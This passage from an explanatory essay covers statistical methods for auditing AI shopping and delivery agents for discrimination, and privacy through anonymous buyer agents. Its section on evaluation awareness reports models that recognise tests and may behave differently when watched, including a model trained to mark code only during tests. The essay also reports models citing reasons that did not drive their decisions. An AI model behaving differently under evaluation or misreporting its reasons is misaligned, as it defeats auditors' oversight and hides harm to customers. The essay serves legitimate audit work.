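If an agent refuses 5% of all orders at random, two identical orders will get different decisions 9.5% of the time. So if an auditor changes the customer's name and the decision changes in 9.5% of cases, that rate alone is not evidence of bias. *Instability Floors* (2026) recommends measuring this background rate for each type of decision and reporting it next to the effect of the trait being tested. McNemar's test avoids the problem by checking whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

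*Instability Floors* also recommends testing the agent with the same settings that customers get. Many auditors set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it give its most likely answer every time. Suppose that, with the customer settings, an agent would refuse one customer 8% of the time and another 3%. At zero temperature it would always serve both, which would hide the gap. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, it would always refuse the first customer and always serve the second, so a two-point gap would look like a 100-point gap.

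Testing many traits also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no bias anywhere, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 needs a p-value below 0.25%. The name effect in the shop example would still be significant. But the correction makes real gaps harder to find. With 36 comparisons, the tester would need about 680 requests per group instead of 325 to detect a difference between rates of 8% and 3%.

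*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested a published prediction that a demographic gap would reverse when models ranked people instead of rating them. The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the study couldn't rule out a reversal of the published size, because the margin of error on the main comparison was wide enough to include one. An operator that reports "no significant bias" should therefore also report the smallest gap its test could have found.

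### Comparing losses

An outcome test compares the losses caused by different groups of customers the agent accepted. If the Black customers caused fewer losses than the white customers, this suggests that the agent holds Black customers to a stricter standard. Gary Becker proposed the test for lending, where an auditor can compare repayment rates without knowing everything the lender knew about each applicant.

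The test can fail because it measures the average customer, while discrimination concerns customers near the cut-off. Suppose an agent knows each customer's true risk and refuses everyone whose risk is above 4.76%, regardless of group. Each group below has 100 customers.

| Group | At 1% risk | At 4% risk | At 8% risk (refused) | Share served | Loss rate among those served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
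| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90% | 2.0% |
| B | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70% | 2.7% |
| C | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 1.0% |

The agent applies the same cut-off to everyone, but the outcome test wrongly suggests that it is stricter with A than with B, because the customers it serves from A cause fewer losses. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a remedy that needs no extra data. Their combined test finds that a group faces a stricter standard only if the decision-maker accepts a smaller share of its members and those it accepts turn out better. The outcome test alone would indicate discrimination against group A, but the agent serves a larger share of A than of B, so the combined test correctly finds none.

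The combined test still gives the wrong answer when comparing A with C. The agent serves fewer customers from C, and those it serves cause fewer losses, so both results wrongly indicate discrimination. This happens because C's customers are either very safe or very risky. Gaebler and Goel prove that their test is right if one group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. B's share of A and B combined meets this condition, rising from 33% to 57% to 75%, but C's share of A and C combined falls from 50% to zero and then rises to 80%.

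Researchers found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. It may not hold as well for a delivery agent, which gives new customers scores close to the area average, while established customers' scores spread out. If one group has many more newcomers, the spread of scores will differ between the groups.

For surcharges, the auditor can compare prices with costs, as ProPublica did for car insurance. Suppose the shop charges one group an average surcharge of $0.80 and loses $0.75 per order on it, while it charges another group $1.60 and loses $0.90 per order. The difference in losses explains 15 cents of the 80-cent difference in surcharges and leaves 65 cents unexplained. But if about one order in 100 loses $80, average losses will vary a lot by chance. Detecting a 65-cent gap would take roughly 2,400 orders per group, and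 the data would still omit everyone who saw the surcharge and left.

### Estimating the cut-off itself

Another response to infra-marginality is to estimate each group's threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed this "threshold test" using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. They assume that an officer estimates the chance that a driver is carrying drugs, weapons or other contraband, and searches the car if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold can vary with the driver's race and the department.

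For each race and department, the data contain only two useful numbers, how often officers search and how often they find something, but the model must estimate three: the average risk, how widely risk varies, and the threshold. The model therefore assumes that risk follows a particular type of curve, whose shape depends on one adjustment for race and another for the department. With this assumption, comparing many departments provides enough information to estimate all three.

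The estimated threshold was 15% for white drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers, so officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence. In Raleigh, the simple outcome test and the threshold test gave opposite results. Searches of Black drivers found contraband 16% of the time, compared with 13% for white drivers, which suggests bias against white drivers under the outcome test. The threshold test instead estimated thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. By its estimates, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because more of those drivers were obviously carrying contraband.

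That explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it without the model's assumptions. Gaebler and Goel object that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that the test takes considerable statistical skill, which discourages people from using it. An auditor of the delivery agent would also need several groups and many areas to compare. The auditor doesn't need to estimate the agent's cut-off if the operator will disclose it.

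The threshold test also detects only one kind of discrimination, which Simoiu and colleagues define as applying different thresholds to different races. An agent that used race to predict theft more accurately and then applied the same threshold to everyone would pass, even though it would still be treating customers differently because of race.

### Two fairness measures that conflict

An auditor with a risk score and good outcome data can check whether the score is calibrated for each group and whether honest customers in each group are equally likely to be refused. Both tests seem reasonable, but an agent usually can't pass both.

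Suppose a risk score has only two values, 11% and 1%, and a shop refuses everyone who scores 11%. The shop has two groups of 1,000 customers each. In the first group, 6% would cause a loss, and in the second, 2% would.

| | Group with 6% risk | Group with 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 11% and refused | 500, of whom 55 would cause a loss | 100, of whom 11 would |
| Scored 1% and served | 500, of whom 5 cause a loss | 900, of whom 9 do |
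| Honest customers refused | 445 of 940 (47%) | 89 of 980 (9%) |
| Risky customers served | 5 of 60 (8%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since in both groups 11% of the people who score 11% would cause a loss, and so would 1% of those who score 1%. Yet an honest customer in the first group is five times as likely to be refused as one in the second.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why, with an equation that holds for any such rule:

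false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of a group's customers who would cause a loss, v is the share of refused customers who would have caused one, and the miss rate is the share of customers who would cause a loss but whom the agent serves anyway, out of all who would cause one. If two groups have the same v but different p, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same miss rate.

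Her example is the COMPAS reoffending score. ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The score's developer answered that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both statements were roughly correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so if a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both races, the error rates had to differ.

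*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores in general. Three conditions can all hold only if the score predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate of harm: the score is calibrated within each group, the harmless members of both groups have the same average score, and so do the risky members. The conditions can hold approximately only if one of these exceptions approximately holds.

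Unequal false positive rates don't prove that an agent is biased, and a calibrated score can still lead it to refuse honest customers in one group more often than in another. The operator should publish both the false positive rates and the calibration for each group, and say which one it tries to equalise. Calibration matters most for a surcharge, because a miscalibrated score makes one group pay for losses it doesn't cause. For a refusal, the false positive rate matters more, because an honest customer who is turned away gains nothing from a score that is accurate on average. The operator can also reduce the conflict between the two measures by collecting better information. If a delivery code or a check on the building's lobby helps the agent separate risky orders from safe ones more accurately, it can refuse fewer honest people in both groups.

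### What the operator should record

To calculate a false positive rate, and to check much else, an outsider needs the operator's records.

| Record | What an auditor can check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal, including late cancellations | Refusal rates by area and group | It misses customers who gave up earlier |
| Every quote and abandoned request | Whether fees or ID checks drove people away | Some people leave for their own reasons |
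| Everything the agent read about the order | Whether a proxy was available to it | The agent may have ignored what it read |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether a complaint and a test concern the same agent | A supplier may change a model without renaming it |
| Risk estimate and cut-off, if there are any | Calibration, and how the agent weighs losses | A language model may not have used the number it gave |
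| Appeals and reversals | Which decisions people overturned, and why | Many customers won't know that they can appeal |
| Results for doubtful customers served at random | How many refused customers were honest | A small sample gives a vague answer |

Abandoned requests matter because an agent can drive people away without refusing anyone. If it asks 30% of customers in one area for ID and half of those asked leave, the shop loses 15% of its customers there, even though the agent's refusal rate is zero.

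The random sample in the last row is the only direct way to address selective labels, the missing outcomes of refused customers. The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose the shop serves 200 randomly chosen customers whom it would otherwise have refused, and six orders end in a loss. The loss rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the true rate could be above or below the 4.76% break-even point. With 1,000 customers and the same loss rate, the margin falls to about 1.1 points, and the auditor could conclude that the cut-off was too strict for these customers as a group.

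The auditor also needs records they can trust. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) lists common obstacles, including limited access, financial ties between auditors and the companies they audit, and self-reported information that nobody can verify. A simple check is to place test orders secretly. If the auditor places 300 orders and finds only 280 in the log, the log is incomplete.

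### Reasons that don't explain the decision

A log can contain a reason for every refusal without showing why the agent refused. In the mortgage audit, models cited credit histories they had not been given as reasons for denying loans.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for the opposite problem, an influence that is missing from the model's written reasoning. It varies one feature at a time in applications for jobs, loans and university places, and uses McNemar's test with a Bonferroni correction to find features that change decisions. A feature that changes decisions but rarely appears in the reasoning counts as an unverbalised bias. The method found such biases in the hiring task, so reading a model's reasoning is not enough to rule them out.

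An auditor can test a stated reason the same way. If the agent says it refused an order because the account was too new, she can send the same order from an older account. If the agent still refuses, account age was not the deciding factor. If it accepts, account age mattered, though something else may have mattered too.

### When the agent recognises the test

Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 said so in about 9% of transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

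A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add certain notes to the code it writes only during tests. The notes can show that the model has recognised a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention one.

It is less clear how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, and the researchers saw no systematic influence on outcomes. In one case, a model suspected a test, decided that it was probably expected to follow a hazardous instruction, and followed it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized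 Evaluation Awareness* cites work on open models in which adding or removing such suspicions barely changed the answers.

A paired test could be weakened even if the agent recognizes only some of the test requests. Suppose an agent normally refuses 8% of customers with Black-sounding names and 3% of those with white-sounding names, but refuses 3% of both groups when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, the auditor will measure refusal rates of 5.5% and 3%. She would need about 1,020 requests per group instead of 325 to detect the gap, and she would underestimate it by half.

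Realistic orders are the best way to keep the agent from recognising an audit. An account with no history that sends the same basket under 40 names looks like a test, and also like fraud, as the students in Boston found when their payment cards were flagged. Auditors can recruit real customers with established accounts, have them buy things they want, and spread the orders over weeks. They can also compare the test results with the operator's logs. If the agent treats groups of customers alike in the test but very differently in the logs, either the real orders differ in some relevant way or the agent behaves differently when an order looks like a test.

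### When the customer is another AI agent

All these methods require information about the customer. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang argue that buyers' AI agents could remove that information. An agent could use its own account, pay with a single-use card and send the parcel to a locker. The seller would then have no name, history or home address to discriminate on.

If all customers bought through anonymous agents, a customer who suspected discrimination would have trouble proving it. To show unequal treatment, she needs a similar customer of another race who got better terms. To show a disparate impact, she needs to know how the rule affected each group. The seller's records would contain neither. Mukherjee and Chang add that a US court can dismiss her case before she gets access to those records, because she must first allege specific facts that only the records could supply. They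 also expect wealthier people to get anonymous agents first, which would leave everyone else exposed to discrimination.

Their argument holds only if the agent hides everything that could identify the customer. They concede in a footnote that a shipping address, payment data or a device's technical fingerprint might do so. A parcel locker's address reveals less than a home address, but most people will choose a locker near home.

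The way an agent shops can also reveal how much its customer would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model buy headphones for invented customers whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. In one condition, the buyer's agent got a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller's agent and guessed the customer's maximum. For every extra dollar the customer was willing to pay, the guess rose by about a dollar. Removing every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation made almost no difference, because the agent's questions still revealed what the customer would pay.

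When the agent instead got a maximum budget and an order to keep it secret, the guess rose by only about 21 cents per dollar. So a shopper may reveal less by giving her agent a number than by telling it about herself, but get less suitable recommendations. The experiment measured willingness to pay, and didn't test whether a seller could infer race or the risk of theft. But it shows that a seller could charge anonymous customers different prices, and their anonymity would remove much of the proof of price discrimination.

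Mukherjee and Chang overlook one source of proof, the paired test. An auditor who sends her own buying agents knows which description she gave each one, so she doesn't need the seller to identify anybody. She can check whether the agents that shop for residents of one neighbourhood consistently get higher quotes. Real customers could help by letting their agents save every quote and refusal and share them with a researcher. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that companies providing such agents could keep records and release them only under a court order.

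Sellers may also refuse to deal with AI buyers at all. Mukherjee and Chang think US law presumably allows this, but they argue that it shouldn't, because refusal restores the seller's ability to discriminate. Amazon has tried to stop Perplexity, whose AI shopping agent buys things on Amazon for its users. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an injunction against the agent (Campbell 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). It reasoned that the user accesses the site by means of the agent (Rijo 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost 2026, *Appeals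 Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

The ruling concerns a preliminary order under one law, and it doesn't oblige any shop to serve AI buyers. A shop can still try to detect and block them, or require every customer to log in. Perplexity's agent can log in to users' own accounts and place orders there, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The shop then has the customer's name, address and order history. It could use them to discriminate, and an auditor with access to its logs could use them to find out whether it did.
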